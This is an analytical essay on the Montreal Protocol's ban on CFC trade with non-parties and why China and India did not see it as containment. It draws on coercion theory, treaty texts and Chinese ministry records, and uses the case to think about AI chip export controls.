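# Why China and India did not treat the Montreal Protocol's trade ban as containment, and whether AI is different

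## The ozone treaty and the two large countries that stayed out

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a treaty of 1987 that first limited, and later ended, the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The most important of them were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which went into refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. Practically every state now belongs to the treaty: Garima (2022), in *India's management and governance in protecting the stratospheric ozone layer*, counts 198 ratifications. The ozone layer also seems to be mending. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranked the Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak loss more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. (One mild season is weak evidence by itself, since the weather moves these figures a good deal from year to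 year.)

The treaty also penalized non-parties, the states that had not joined, by requiring its parties to stop trading CFCs with them. China and India were still non-parties when the ban took effect. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Neither government is known to have described the ban as a plan by rivals to hold it down, though India did resent it as unequal pressure. Why the resentment went no further matters again because governments now restrict trade in AI chips, and the Montreal ban looks like a precedent.

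### What CFCs did

A thin layer of ozone in the stratosphere absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs break down this ozone, although for decades nobody had reason to suspect this. The first CFC, CFC-12, dates from 1928, and General Motors used it as a refrigerant (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). It was a very good refrigerant because it was cheap, non-toxic, non-flammable, and so stable that it hardly reacted with anything.

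CFCs damage the ozone layer because they are so stable. They react with nothing near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule, comes out of the reaction intact, and goes on to destroy another. CFCs can persist for 40 to 150 years, so even a complete halt to production would not end the damage quickly.

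Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two scientists working in the United States, proposed this mechanism in 1974. *India and the North-South Politics of Global Environmental Issues* (Rajan, 1994) reports that they assumed CFCs would keep escaping at about 800,000 tons a year, the 1972 rate of production. At that rate, they forecast, the stratosphere would hold half a million tons of chlorine within thirty years, enough to destroy between 20 and 40% of the ozone. No one had yet measured any loss, and producers argued for more research before any controls. In May 1985, a British Antarctic Survey team published observations of falling ozone over Antarctica and suggested a link with rising CFC concentrations.

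Extra ultraviolet light can cause skin cancer and eye damage, suppress the immune system and impair plant growth. A kilogram of CFC has the same effect on the ozone layer whether it leaks from a refrigerator in Delhi or one in Detroit, so no country could protect itself by cleaning up only its own factories. On treaties, Rajan similarly argues that even a group of powerful states acting alone was likely to fall short.

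Pfluger's claim that ozone loss harms all nations equally seems too strong, because skin cancer from ultraviolet light is mostly a danger to people with pale skin. Rajan reports that Indian policy makers tended to dismiss it as "the white man's problem". A. P. Mitra, the Indian government's chief scientific adviser on ozone, told a conference in February 1989 that there was no evidence of a major change in skin melanoma across India's range of latitudes. More ultraviolet light could still damage eyes, immune systems and crops in India, and some Indian scientists worried about this because ozone levels there were low to begin with. Every country therefore stood to lose something, but the countries that had made most of the CFCs also had the most obvious reason to fear ozone loss.

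### What the 1987 treaty required

Governments reached the treaty in two steps. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to little more than cooperating on research and sharing data, because the negotiators had deadlocked over controls. The United States and its allies wanted a ban on CFCs in spray cans, the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, and each side was proposing roughly what it had already done at home. Then in September 1986 Du Pont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, came out in favour of limits. By December the US government was proposing an eventual cut of 95%, while the Europeans offered a freeze. After months of bargaining, the two sides settled on a cut of half.

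The original text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), sets limits on both production and "consumption". Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it can destroy. The baseline year is 1986. A developed country that consumed 100 units of CFCs in that year could consume:

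- 100 units a year from July 1989 (the freeze),
- 80 units a year from July 1993,
- 50 units a year from July 1998.

The parties could cancel the last step by a two-thirds vote, provided that the majority also accounted for two thirds of the parties' consumption. The limits on production were a little looser than those on consumption. A producer could exceed them by 10% of its 1986 output, and by 15% at the final stage, partly to supply developing countries, for which the cuts were delayed by ten years. Halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, were subject only to a freeze, from early 1992.

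This timetable was soon out of date. On 30 September 1987, two weeks after the signing, an expedition organised by NASA announced that it had found enough chlorine over Antarctica to destroy ozone. The negotiators had known that the results were coming but had gone ahead for fear of losing momentum, and they had included a procedure for tightening the limits. The parties used that procedure in London in June 1990, when they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000. The revised schedule, reprinted in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium of treaties, moved the 50% cut forward to January 1995. The consolidated text in the University of Oslo's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) includes a later limit of zero for developed countries from January 1996, except for agreed essential uses and some production for developing countries. The treaty that China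 and India eventually joined was therefore much stricter than the one they had declined to sign.

### Small producers with room to grow

Neither China nor India looks important in the production figures of the time. Rajan, citing US Environmental Protection Agency estimates, attributes about 85% of world CFC production to the United States and the European Community and another 9 to 10% to the Soviet Union. That left about 5% for the whole developing world. India made less than 0.5% of the world total. Consumption was nearly as lopsided. Pfluger puts the developed countries at under a quarter of the world's population and 88% of its CFC use, or about twenty times as much per head as everyone else.

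The developed countries worried about the growth of the CFC industry in China and India. The two countries held 35% of the world's population and had invested in the industry throughout the 1980s. By 1989 China had twelve factories making CFCs and India had four. India's factories produced about 7,000 tons that year but could make 15,000, and the government had allowed further expansion in 1988. Around four fifths of the output went into refrigeration and air conditioning, which a growing middle class was buying more of. Indian firms had also begun to export refrigerators to the Soviet Union and the Middle East, and South Korea had shown interest in buying Indian CFCs.

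The treaty allowed a developing country, during its ten-year delay, to consume up to 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person each year. For China, with 1.1 billion people, that came to roughly 330,000 tons a year, about two fifths of what the world produced in 1972. China was nowhere near that ceiling. But Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would add an amount equal to the world's CFC production in 1986, even if all four kept to the rules. The projection depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, but even half that increase would be a serious problem. Within a few decades, growing refrigerator use in China and India could offset much of the reduction the Americans and Europeans were about to make.

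### From Vienna to accession

India took little part in making the treaty. It did not attend the Vienna conference, partly to save foreign exchange, and it sent only an observer without negotiating powers to Montreal. The trade restrictions surprised its government, and the Indian press said so. China had at least sent observers to a UN working group on ozone in 1986, at the urging of its scientists. Neither country signed in 1987. Both joined later by accession, the formal act by which a state that did not sign a treaty becomes bound by it.

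| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention |
| 16 September 1987 | Twenty-four states and the European Community sign the Montreal Protocol |
| 1 January 1989 | The Protocol enters into force |
| March 1989 | Britain and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) hold a conference in London, where India and China object to the terms and call for a global fund |
| 2–5 May 1989 | The parties hold their first meeting, in Helsinki, and promise to look for ways of funding developing countries |
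| 29 June 1990 | The parties adopt the London Amendment, which creates a fund |
| 14 June 1991 | China accedes to the Protocol and the London Amendment |
| 19 June 1992 | India accedes to both |
| 10 August 1992 | The London Amendment enters into force |

Pfluger's article gives the wrong accession dates. It has China signing in June 1990 and India a day later, and it puts the London Amendment in 1991. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat, which keeps the treaty's records, lists China's accession under 14 June 1991 and India's under 19 June 1992. The Dutch Treaty Database gives the same dates in its lists of parties for the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* and the *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. An Indian government statement, the High Commission of India, Nairobi's *Montreal Protocol* (2025), also says India joined in June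 1992. Perhaps Pfluger confused the political bargain of June 1990 with the legal acts that followed it.

Pfluger's mistaken dates matter because they make the two countries look like a bloc that signed within a day of getting its fund. China actually took almost a year after the London meeting to sign and India almost two, so the two governments could easily have had different reasons.

The developing countries did not hold out as a group either. The Dutch Treaty Database lists Mexico's ratification, in March 1988, as the first. Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria joined later that year. Brazil, another large country with a growing use of CFCs, acceded in March 1990, three months before the parties agreed on any fund. But South Korea waited until February 1992, and Indonesia, which had signed in 1988, ratified only a week after India. Whatever kept China and India out evidently did not affect every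 large developing country equally.

### Why the ban did not look like containment

A rule that cut poor and populous countries off from trade in useful chemicals could have looked like containment, a policy meant to limit a rival's power whatever the rival agrees to. Developing countries already had a similar suspicion when they went to the UN's first environment conference, in Stockholm in 1972. They were half convinced that rich countries were using environmental protection to obstruct their development, and according to Rajan, many had been reluctant to attend at all.

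Even allies suspected each other's motives over CFCs. European firms alleged that the United States wanted a ban to open markets for American substitutes. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, later said of the difficulties at Montreal that "it was all who was going to gain an edge over who". It is a little surprising that the Chinese and Indian governments are not known to have seen a strategic scheme in the treaty, given that British and French chemical companies suspected an American plan for commercial gain.

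There are three explanations to test for why China and India did not treat the trade ban as containment. The grace period may have made the treaty less threatening, because a ten-year delay let both countries keep expanding their refrigerator industries after they joined. The money may have persuaded them, as Pfluger believes, since the Multilateral Fund was meant to cover the agreed costs of giving up CFCs and came with promises of technology. Or the chemicals may have mattered too little strategically, since no great power's military or economic position depended on keeping CFCs away from China or India. All three could be true, but they have different implications for AI. Negotiators can include a delay or a fund in an agreement about chips, but they cannot remove the rivalry between the countries involved.

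## The ban on trade with outsiders, and whether it was coercion

The trade ban, in Article 4 of the Protocol, is a set of rules with different starting dates. The two that threatened outsiders most, a ban on selling them CFCs and a ban on buying products such as refrigerators from them, had not taken effect when China and India joined. The two governments were therefore reacting mainly to rules that were about to take effect, and only slightly to those already in force.

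### The rules and their dates

*International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989), a report for the US Department of Energy, reprints the original text of the article. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) prints the same text beside the changes the parties made in London in June 1990.

| Paragraph | What parties had to do about non-parties | From | In force before China and India joined? |
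|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop importing CFCs and halons from them | 1 January 1990 | Yes |
| 2 | Stop exporting CFCs and halons to them (in 1987, developing parties only) | 1 January 1993 | No |
| 3 | Stop importing listed products that contain the chemicals | 27 May 1993 at the latest | No |
| 4 | Decide whether to stop importing products made with the chemicals | Decision due by 1 January 1994 | No, and the parties decided against it |
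| 5 | Discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals | 1 January 1989 | Yes |
| 6 | Give no new aid, credit or insurance for exports that help to make the chemicals | 1 January 1989 | Yes |

The parties agreed on the list of products for paragraph 3 in Nairobi in June 1991, a week after China's accession, and it took effect on 27 May 1992. It covered vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation panels and pre-polymers (ingredients for foam). Parties then had a year to stop importing these goods from outsiders. A party that objected to the list did not have to apply it. Singapore objected, but by November 1992 it intended to withdraw most of its objections. A summary box in *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by the OECD (a group of rich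 industrial countries), dates the import ban itself to May 1992, which is a year too early. The study's main text gives the correct date.

Paragraph 4 could have reached much further. Manufacturers in the 1980s used CFCs to clean circuit boards and freeze food, so a ban on goods made with the chemicals might have covered televisions, video recorders and computers. An expert panel considered such a ban in 1993 and advised against it, because CFCs used as a solvent leave no trace in the finished product that a customs officer could find. The parties accepted this advice at their meeting in Bangkok that year.

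Paragraphs 5 and 6 concern the means of making CFCs at home. Paragraph 5 is weakly worded. It tells parties to "discourage" exports of CFC-making technology to countries outside the protocol, and the parties strengthened it only a little in 1990, when they promised to do so "to the fullest practicable extent". Under paragraph 6, which is firmer, a government that had joined could not, for example, give new export insurance for the sale of a CFC plant to India while India stayed out. Paragraph 7 exempts equipment for recycling CFCs or developing substitutes from both rules.

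Under paragraph 8, a non-party could keep trading with parties if a meeting of the parties found that it was complying with the controls and had supplied data to show this. Colombia received such an exemption from 1 January 1993, pending its accession. The 1987 version of the exemption covered only a non-party's exports to parties, and the London Amendment extended it to imports from them.

The exemption helped developing countries less than it appears to. To qualify, a non-party had to comply fully with Article 2, which sets the developed countries' timetable, and with Article 4 itself. The ten-year delay in Article 5 applies only to parties. On a plain reading, a developing country that wanted to keep its trade without joining had to cut its CFCs ten years sooner than if it had joined, and also had to apply the trade ban to other non-parties.

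For China and India, the trade ban was almost entirely a threat and caused very little actual loss. A state becomes a party ninety days after it deposits its accession, so China was a party from September 1991 and India from September 1992, before the export ban of January 1993 and the product ban of that May. While they were outside, the main rule in force stopped parties from buying their CFCs. China lost almost nothing because it was short of CFCs. India had some hopes of exporting them, but South Korea, the buyer that had shown interest, was also outside the treaty until 1992 and free to buy.

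### The export clause and India's proposal

Under the 1987 text of paragraph 2, only developing parties had to stop exporting CFCs to outsiders. If India had joined, an Indian company could not have sold CFCs to a non-party after January 1993, but Du Pont still could have. The limit to developing parties is easy to miss because it depends on a cross-reference to Article 5. McDonald describes the rule as a ban on all exports to outsiders, although the appendix to McDonald's report has the correct wording.

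The treaty also limited developed countries' sales to non-parties. From January 1993, Article 3 no longer let a party subtract those exports when it calculated its consumption. A country allowed to consume 80 units could make 90 and sell 10 to a developing country inside the treaty, because its consumption would count as 80. If it sold the same 10 to a non-party, its consumption would count as 90 and it would be in breach. It could supply the non-party only by leaving its own users short. The OECD study interprets the rule as a way to make exporters press their customers to join.

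So a developed party could sell to outsiders with a penalty, while a developing party could not sell to them at all. The difference may have been deliberate, because developing parties could expand their production during the ten-year delay, and without some restriction one of them might have become the main supplier to the countries that stayed out. But the clause explicitly singled out developing parties in a treaty that was supposed to make allowances for them.

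India proposed that the ban apply to every party's exports, and the London Amendment adopted this. The new paragraph requires each party to ban exports to non-parties from 1 January 1993 and does not mention Article 5. The same wording appears in the later consolidated text from the University of Oslo.

The change made life outside the treaty harder, which is a little odd because India was itself an outsider in June 1990. The 1987 text let American and European producers keep selling to a non-party as long as they were willing to use their allowances on it, but the 1990 text banned those sales. India could withstand this because its factories were running at about half their capacity. China was much more exposed. India's proposal suggests that it objected more to the discrimination than to a ban itself, and it seems to have been bargaining as a country that expected to join.

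### What the ban was for

According to the OECD study, the trade rules were meant to bring every country into the treaty and, as long as some stayed out, to stop CFC production from moving to those countries. CFCs damage the ozone layer wherever they are released, so moving a plant from Europe to a non-party would give that country a factory without helping the ozone layer. There are few documented cases of such relocation, but that isn't strong evidence that the ban prevented it, because nearly every country soon joined the treaty, which left companies hardly anywhere to relocate.

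The trade ban also reflected commercial self-interest. Parties that gave up CFCs did not want their manufacturers undercut by rivals who still used them, and a suspicious Indian or Chinese government could reasonably have noticed that the rule protected American refrigerator makers as well as the ozone layer.

Still, the ban's main purpose makes it a poor fit for containment. The negotiators wanted outsiders to join, and a country could end the ban on itself by doing so. A government trying to contain a rival would be unlikely to give it that option. Each accession also reduced the number of countries the ban applied to. By 1997 the treaty had 163 parties, and only 24 states, with about 120 million people between them, remained outside. The rules on CFC trade with non-parties had almost nothing left to restrict.

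### China outside the treaty

China is the best example of what the ban could have done. Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* reports that imports met 40% of China's CFC use in 1991 and 10% of its halon use.

Chinese plants made about 60% of the CFCs that the country's industries used. If China had stayed out of the treaty past January 1993, the parties would no longer have exported CFCs to it. Its industries would have had to manage with that 60%, buy from a country outside the treaty, or wait while Chinese plants raised their output by two thirds. Few sellers would have been left outside the treaty, since the United States, the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union were all parties, and developing countries together had made only about 5% of the world's CFCs.

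Raising output by two thirds would only have kept use level, and use was rising quickly. According to the OECD study, China's consumption of CFCs and halons, weighted by the damage they do, rose from 46,600 tons in 1986 to 90,900 in 1994.

The shortage would probably have hurt Chinese refrigerator makers for several years, but not permanently. Chinese production caught up with demand during the 1990s, and by 1997 imports had fallen to 5% of CFC use. This happened inside the treaty, with access to foreign equipment that paragraphs 5 and 6 would have made harder to get. But the technology for making CFCs was sixty years old, and China already had twelve factories using it.

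Refrigerators were the other worry. If China stayed out, parties would have to turn away Chinese refrigerators containing CFCs from May 1993, and the ministry in charge of the refrigerator factories favoured joining partly for that reason. The OECD study reports that China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991. The ban on products can't have caused this fall directly, because it had not begun. Chinese firms that switched to CFC-free technology increased their exports, so foreign customers may have been avoiding CFCs without any order from their governments. If that is right, the firms needed to make refrigerators without CFCs to keep these sales, whether or not China joined.

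### Threats, offers and baselines

Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969), which set the terms for most of the later debate, distinguishes threats from offers by comparing your position if you refuse a proposal with a baseline, which is your position if no one had made it. A robber's demand for money is a threat because refusing leaves you worse off than if he had never appeared, while a shopkeeper's proposal is an offer because refusing leaves you where you were before. On Nozick's account, people are normally coerced by threats.

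Choosing the baseline is hard. Nozick uses the normal and expected course of events, and "expected" can mean either what one would predict or what morality requires. Consider a slave owner who beats a slave every day and now proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with what the slave would predict, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick also imagines a drug dealer who has regularly sold to an addict and suddenly demands a further service before selling again. The dealer ought not to be selling drugs at all, but it still seems natural to say that he is threatening the addict. Nozick suggests that when the two baselines conflict, we should use the one that the person receiving the proposal prefers.

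Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) puts more weight on rights. On his view, a proposal coerces someone if it leaves him no reasonable alternative and the other side had no right to make it. A prosecutor who offers a plea bargain does not coerce the defendant, however unpleasant the choice, because the prosecutor is entitled to put him on trial. On the same view, the dealer would presumably be entitled to stop selling, so the two theories can give different answers about a supplier who withdraws something harmful.

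Scott Anderson's entry on coercion in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* contrasts these accounts with an older tradition that focuses less on baselines and more on one side's power to stop the other from acting. By that test, it matters in itself that the parties made nearly all of the world's CFCs, because this gave them the means to harm countries that refused to join.

A workable definition of coercing a state is getting it to act by threatening to leave it worse off than a stated baseline. This leaves open whether the coercion is wrong, which seems right, because people can agree that a measure was a threat and still disagree about whether it was justified. The definition also distinguishes coercion from containment, because a state can escape a coercive measure by doing what the other side wants.

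### Was the ban coercive?

The argument that it was has five premises:

1. The parties announced that outsiders would lose trade unless they joined, or at least complied.
2. Losing this trade would leave an outsider worse off than the baseline.
3. The parties meant the prospect of this loss to bring outsiders in.
4. The outsiders had no reasonable alternative to joining.
5. The outsiders joined because of the threat.

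The first premise follows directly from Article 4. The third is nearly as certain, since the OECD study describes the restrictions as a disincentive, or even a penalty, for staying out. The parties also needed the ban to stop production from relocating, but a measure that serves that purpose can still be a threat.

The second premise depends on the baseline, and at least three are plausible.

If the baseline is what outsiders were buying and selling in 1989, the ban threatened China with a serious loss and India with a smaller one. But under the phase-out agreed in London, Chinese importers were going to lose most of their foreign suppliers by 2000 anyway. The ban threatened to bring that loss forward by up to seven years and to shut China out of the extra production allowed for developing parties. This was still a threat, though a milder one than the 40% figure suggests.

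**A right to trade.** The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty of the time, required its members to treat each other's goods equally and prohibited most import and export bans. India had belonged to it since 1948. China was not a member in these years and joined its successor, the World Trade Organization, only in 2001. On this baseline, India had a legal claim to the trade and China had none, although China stood to lose more.

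India's claim might have failed all the same. GATT makes exceptions for measures that are necessary to protect life or health, and for measures that conserve an exhaustible natural resource if the country also restricts its own production or use. The parties to the Protocol were certainly restricting their own. The exceptions don't cover arbitrary discrimination between countries in the same condition, and here the OECD study points out that paragraph 8 exempted any outsider that complied, so that the ban did not discriminate by membership as such. This works well for a rich outsider. It works badly for a developing one. Inside the treaty, India could expand its use of CFCs for ten years and trade freely with other parties. Outside it, an identical India would lose that trade unless it met the developed countries' timetable, and the only difference between the two Indias is membership. India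 would have had an arguable case, but no GATT member ever brought one. (Governments had political reasons to leave a popular environmental treaty alone, so their silence doesn't settle the law.)

The strongest defence of the ban is that if every state has a duty not to damage the ozone layer, nobody is entitled to a supply of CFCs, so a party that stops selling them takes away nothing the buyer had a claim to. This might be enough to show that there was no coercion on Wertheimer's view, but it is not enough on Nozick's, because the outsiders resemble the addict in his example, who has been buying drugs for years and would rather go on buying them.

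It is hard to say what the duty was. The treaty allowed a developing party up to 0.3 kg of CFCs a head each year, so it cannot have been a duty to use none. The OECD study's figures for 1986, divided by population, come to about 1.5 kg a head in the United States, 0.04 kg in China and 0.003 kg in India, so neither China nor India was using too much by the parties' own standard. At most, they could owe a promise to limit their use later. But a country that declines to promise this on unfair terms has not obviously done anything wrong, and India and China were disputing whether the terms were fair. The ban therefore became easier to justify after June 1990, when the parties added funding to the terms, even though they made the ban itself stricter at the same meeting.

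The fourth premise is true of only some countries. A small country that had no CFC plant, and whose export industry depended on the chemicals, had little choice but to join. India could supply itself, and China could probably have done so after a few years. The OECD study concludes that the trade rules were not enough reason to join for countries that had large home markets and could become self-sufficient.

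The fifth premise is the weakest. China and India both stayed out when the first import ban took effect in January 1990, and joined only after the parties had agreed on a fund. Chinese ministries certainly discussed the trade rules, but there is no good way to tell how much the rules influenced the decision to join. The parties seem to have tried to coerce China and India, mildly and for a defensible purpose, but that pressure alone would probably not have made them join.

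### A threat that need not be carried out

Scott Barrett, an economist who writes on environmental treaties, offers another reason why the ban left so little visible damage. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he argues that a credible trade threat can bring every country into a treaty, leaving no one to carry it out against.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Ten identical countries each decide whether to give up CFCs. A country that gives them up loses 5, but every country, including that one, gains 1. Each country also gains 1 from trade with each of the other nine. If all ten give up CFCs, each gets 10 − 5 + 9 = 14. If none does, each gets only the 9 from trade.

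| Situation | Each party gets | The one holdout gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nine join, trade continues | 9 − 5 + 9 = 13 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Nine join, no trade with the holdout | 9 − 5 + 8 = 12 | 9 + 0 = 9 |
| All ten join | 10 − 5 + 9 = 14 | (none) |

Without a ban, the holdout gets 18 outside the treaty and 14 inside, so it stays out. Every other country reasons the same way, and the treaty fails. With a ban, the holdout gets 9 outside and 14 inside, so it joins, and nobody loses any trade.

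The relocation of CFC factories, which made the parties want a trade ban, can also make their threat to enforce it credible. Without relocation, the threat looks empty, because the table gives each of the nine parties 12 if they ban trade with the holdout and 13 if they continue it. But suppose that if trade continues, factories move to the holdout, and the extra damage lowers each party's payoff by 2. Continuing to trade then gives each party 11, while the ban still gives it 12, so the parties prefer to enforce the ban, and the holdout can see that they do.

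The ban attracts new members only after enough countries have joined. A country that joins alone gives up 5, gains 1, and loses its trade with all nine outsiders. Joining benefits a country only once seven others are in, and then the rest follow. The real treaty had a rule that may have helped with this. It could not enter into force until at least eleven states, together accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it, so no government had to start boycotting outsiders when only a few others had joined.

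Ten identical countries are a poor model of China or India. Suppose instead that one country is large and fairly self-sufficient, so that its trade with each partner is worth only 0.3 to it. When the other nine have joined, it gets 9 outside under the ban and 10 − 5 + 2.7 = 7.7 inside, so it stays out unless the parties pay it a little over 1.3 to join. Without the ban, it would get 11.7 outside, and they would have to pay it over 4. In this example, the ban isn't enough to bring the country in, but it cuts the necessary payment by about two thirds. That seems a better description of what happened with China and India than an account in which either the ban or the money alone brought them in.

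South Korea is closer to Barrett's simple case. It was becoming self-sufficient in CFCs, with home production rising from 36% of consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and according to the OECD study its expected costs of adapting were far above what it could hope to get from the fund. But it had exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and paragraph 4 held out the possibility of a ban on goods made with CFCs. South Korea joined in February 1992. The parties decided the following year that such a ban was impractical. If fear for its electronics exports did help to bring South Korea in, then it gave way to a threat that the parties turned out to be unable to carry out. (The OECD study also lists half a dozen other reasons that it had for joining, so the "if" is a real one.)

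Neither China nor India ever lost its supply of CFCs or its refrigerator sales to the ban. By Barrett's argument, this doesn't show that the ban put no pressure on them, because a threat that works perfectly causes no losses either. But neither government could point to closed factories or cancelled contracts, and resentment of a treaty clause is easier to get over than resentment of an actual embargo.

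### Taiwan, which could not join

All of this assumes that outsiders could join the Protocol, but Taiwan could not. Only states and regional economic organisations may join, and they do so through the UN Secretary-General. Since 1971 the UN has recognised the government in Beijing as the only representative of China. Taiwan also traded heavily, so it had a lot to lose if parties stopped selling it CFCs or buying its goods.

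Taiwan's early behaviour was mixed. McDonald reports that on 21 November 1987, nine weeks after the signing in Montreal, Taiwan removed eight CFCs from a list of substances it was encouraging its industries to produce. (Perhaps these were the eight chemicals the treaty controlled, which were five CFCs and three halons.) Taiwan made no CFCs then, but Formosa Plastics was planning to start in 1989. Taiwan eventually followed the developed countries' timetable and phased out CFCs by 1996, even though it had no vote in the treaty, no ten-year delay and no claim on the fund.

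Taiwan could not join the protocol, so a threat to cut off its trade unless it joined would have made no sense. Whether the ban was coercion or something worse therefore depends on whether Taiwan could keep its trade under paragraph 8 by complying without joining. If it could, the parties were making a demand that Taiwan was able to meet, and the ban was coercion on rather harsh terms. In November 1992 the parties made this route easier by provisionally exempting from the export ban any non-party that reported full compliance, with supporting data, by 31 March 1993. But the exemption is for a "State not party to this Protocol", and a meeting of the parties made the final decision on each case. China had been a party since 1991 and was unlikely to help Taiwan qualify as a state.

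If that had closed the route, Taiwan would have faced a penalty it could do nothing to lift. To Taiwan's government, this would have looked very much like containment. But nobody had designed the rule to weaken Taiwan, which was exposed to it because of an old dispute over recognition unrelated to refrigerants. A trade rule can thus act as containment on a government its drafters hardly considered. China and India were in a different position because the parties badly wanted them to join, and either could end the threat by doing so.

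## How the Chinese and Indian governments read the ban

A government that objects to a trade rule may mean that the terms are unfair, that others are forcing it to accept them, or that a rival is using the rule to keep it weak. An angry speech can contain all three complaints, but we can tell them apart because they have different remedies.

Better terms should settle a complaint about fairness, but they may not settle one about coercion, because a country can think a deal reasonable and still resent that it was not free to refuse. A government that complains of containment suspects that its rival aims to hold it back. It has little reason to trust improved terms, because it will expect the rival to look for another way to do so.

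| Complaint | What officials would say | What the government would do |
|---|---|---|
| The terms are unfair | Our obligations don't match our share of the damage or our ability to pay | Propose amendments, and join once it gets enough of them |
| Others are coercing us | We can't afford to stay out, whatever we think of the terms | Add up the cost of refusing, and join reluctantly or just before a deadline |
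| A rival is trying to contain us | The environmental purpose is a pretext for limiting our power | Build up its own supply, look for sellers outside the treaty, distrust offers of help |

A government can also feel pressure without complaining about it. If officials privately add up what their country would lose by staying outside a treaty, the threat is influencing them, but they may accept it as unavoidable without thinking it wrong.

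Words such as "domination" and "imperialism" are harder to classify because they accuse the other side of a bad motive, but that motive is often profit rather than containment. A chemical company that wants India as a captive customer hopes the Indian market will grow, while a state trying to contain India would prefer that it didn't.

### China's ministries and the refrigerator trade

In 1987 the State Council, China's cabinet, asked the National Environmental Protection Agency to coordinate a study of what China would gain and lose by signing the Protocol. Ten years later, Jimin Zhao interviewed officials from several of the agencies involved. According to Zhao and Ortolano, the ministries that took part in the study were preoccupied with trade, because Article 4 threatened imports and exports that mattered to China.

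The ministries disagreed largely because their factories made different things. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised the refrigerator manufacturers, wanted China to join so that those manufacturers could keep selling to countries inside the treaty. It argued that giving up CFCs would do no great economic harm as long as substitutes were available. The Ministry of Chemical Industry expected those substitutes to come from abroad, and feared that some of its own CFC plants, most of which had only just opened, would have to close. The State Planning Commission opposed joining at first because it thought China lacked both the money and the technology to replace CFCs, and feared that the treaty would slow economic growth.

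All of these arguments were about factories and sales. Light industry worried about being outside the treaty, while the chemical ministry worried about being inside it. Neither position depended on a view of American and European motives for the trade ban, and the ministries could have had the same argument about a rule written by countries they trusted completely.

Some officials thought that China had an international duty to reduce its output, and that it could lead other developing countries in a campaign for assistance. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid. This condition addressed the planners' worry about costs and still allowed China to join later, as light industry wanted.

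The officials interviewed may have forgotten, or preferred not to mention, some of the old suspicions. They were recalling events from up to a decade earlier, and by then several of their agencies were working on projects that the treaty's fund was paying for. But they described open disagreement between ministries, so they were not simply repeating an official story that China had always wanted to protect the ozone layer.

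The refrigerator industry still remembers the phase-out as a matter of exports. UNIDO's *China's story of eliminating Freon* (2019) reports that Feng Jiang, president of the China Household Electrical Appliances Association, said on Chinese state television that the industry's exports would have suffered if it had not given up the chemicals. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, ran many of the Chinese projects, so neither it nor the industry had much reason to dwell on grievances. Feng was talking about the whole phase-out, not Article 4, but his reasoning is close to that of the light industry ministry thirty years earlier.

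### What Chinese officials said abroad and wrote at home

The interviews can be checked against documents from the time. *中国の初期環境外交と地球環境問題をめぐる国際交渉* (大塚 2021), Kenji Otsuka's Japanese-language study of China's early environmental diplomacy, quotes several of them. At the London conference in March 1989, Chinese delegates proposed a principle of fairness under which those who emitted more should cut more. At Helsinki in May, where China was an observer, they told the parties that the Protocol's purpose was good and they could accept most of it, but that some provisions were very unfair.

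The Chinese delegation also said at Helsinki that it could not accept any attempt to profit commercially from developing countries that were already making sacrifices for the environment. It was accusing someone of greed rather than containment.

The delegates' report to their own government after Helsinki is better evidence than the speeches, because they had less need to be tactful in it. They wrote that the treaty contained clauses that would hurt developing economies. But they also warned that China might lose the support of world opinion if it insisted too much on looser controls, and that staying out of the treaty for long would be very disadvantageous. They advised joining as soon as possible.

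This is the best sign that the Chinese government felt pressure, though it is less clear that the pressure came from the trade ban. The delegates made the point about non-parties while noting that China had many issues to argue out with the industrial countries, so they may have been thinking as much about losing a voice in the negotiations as about losing trade. Either way, they presented the disadvantage as a reason to join and did not accuse anyone of wronging China by creating it.

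In October 1989, Song Jian, a member of the State Council who chaired its environmental commission, told the commission that the countries that had grown rich first and damaged the ozone layer were now pressing the third world and pushing the responsibility onto it. He concluded that China must attend every important environmental conference and argue its case there. If he had thought the whole process was a trap, he would more likely have advised his colleagues to stay away, or at least to prepare to do without foreign chemicals.

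In July 1990 the same commission approved a set of principles for China's environmental diplomacy. One of them rejected the use of environmental protection as a new trade barrier or as an extra condition on aid. Another passage criticised an unnamed major power for proposing that all countries cut CFCs equally. The objection to trade barriers could easily apply to Article 4, but it would be a strange protest, because China had announced only a month before that it would join the treaty. (大塚 at one point treats this announcement as the accession itself, which came a year later.) The commission was probably setting out a general position for future negotiations, including those on climate change.

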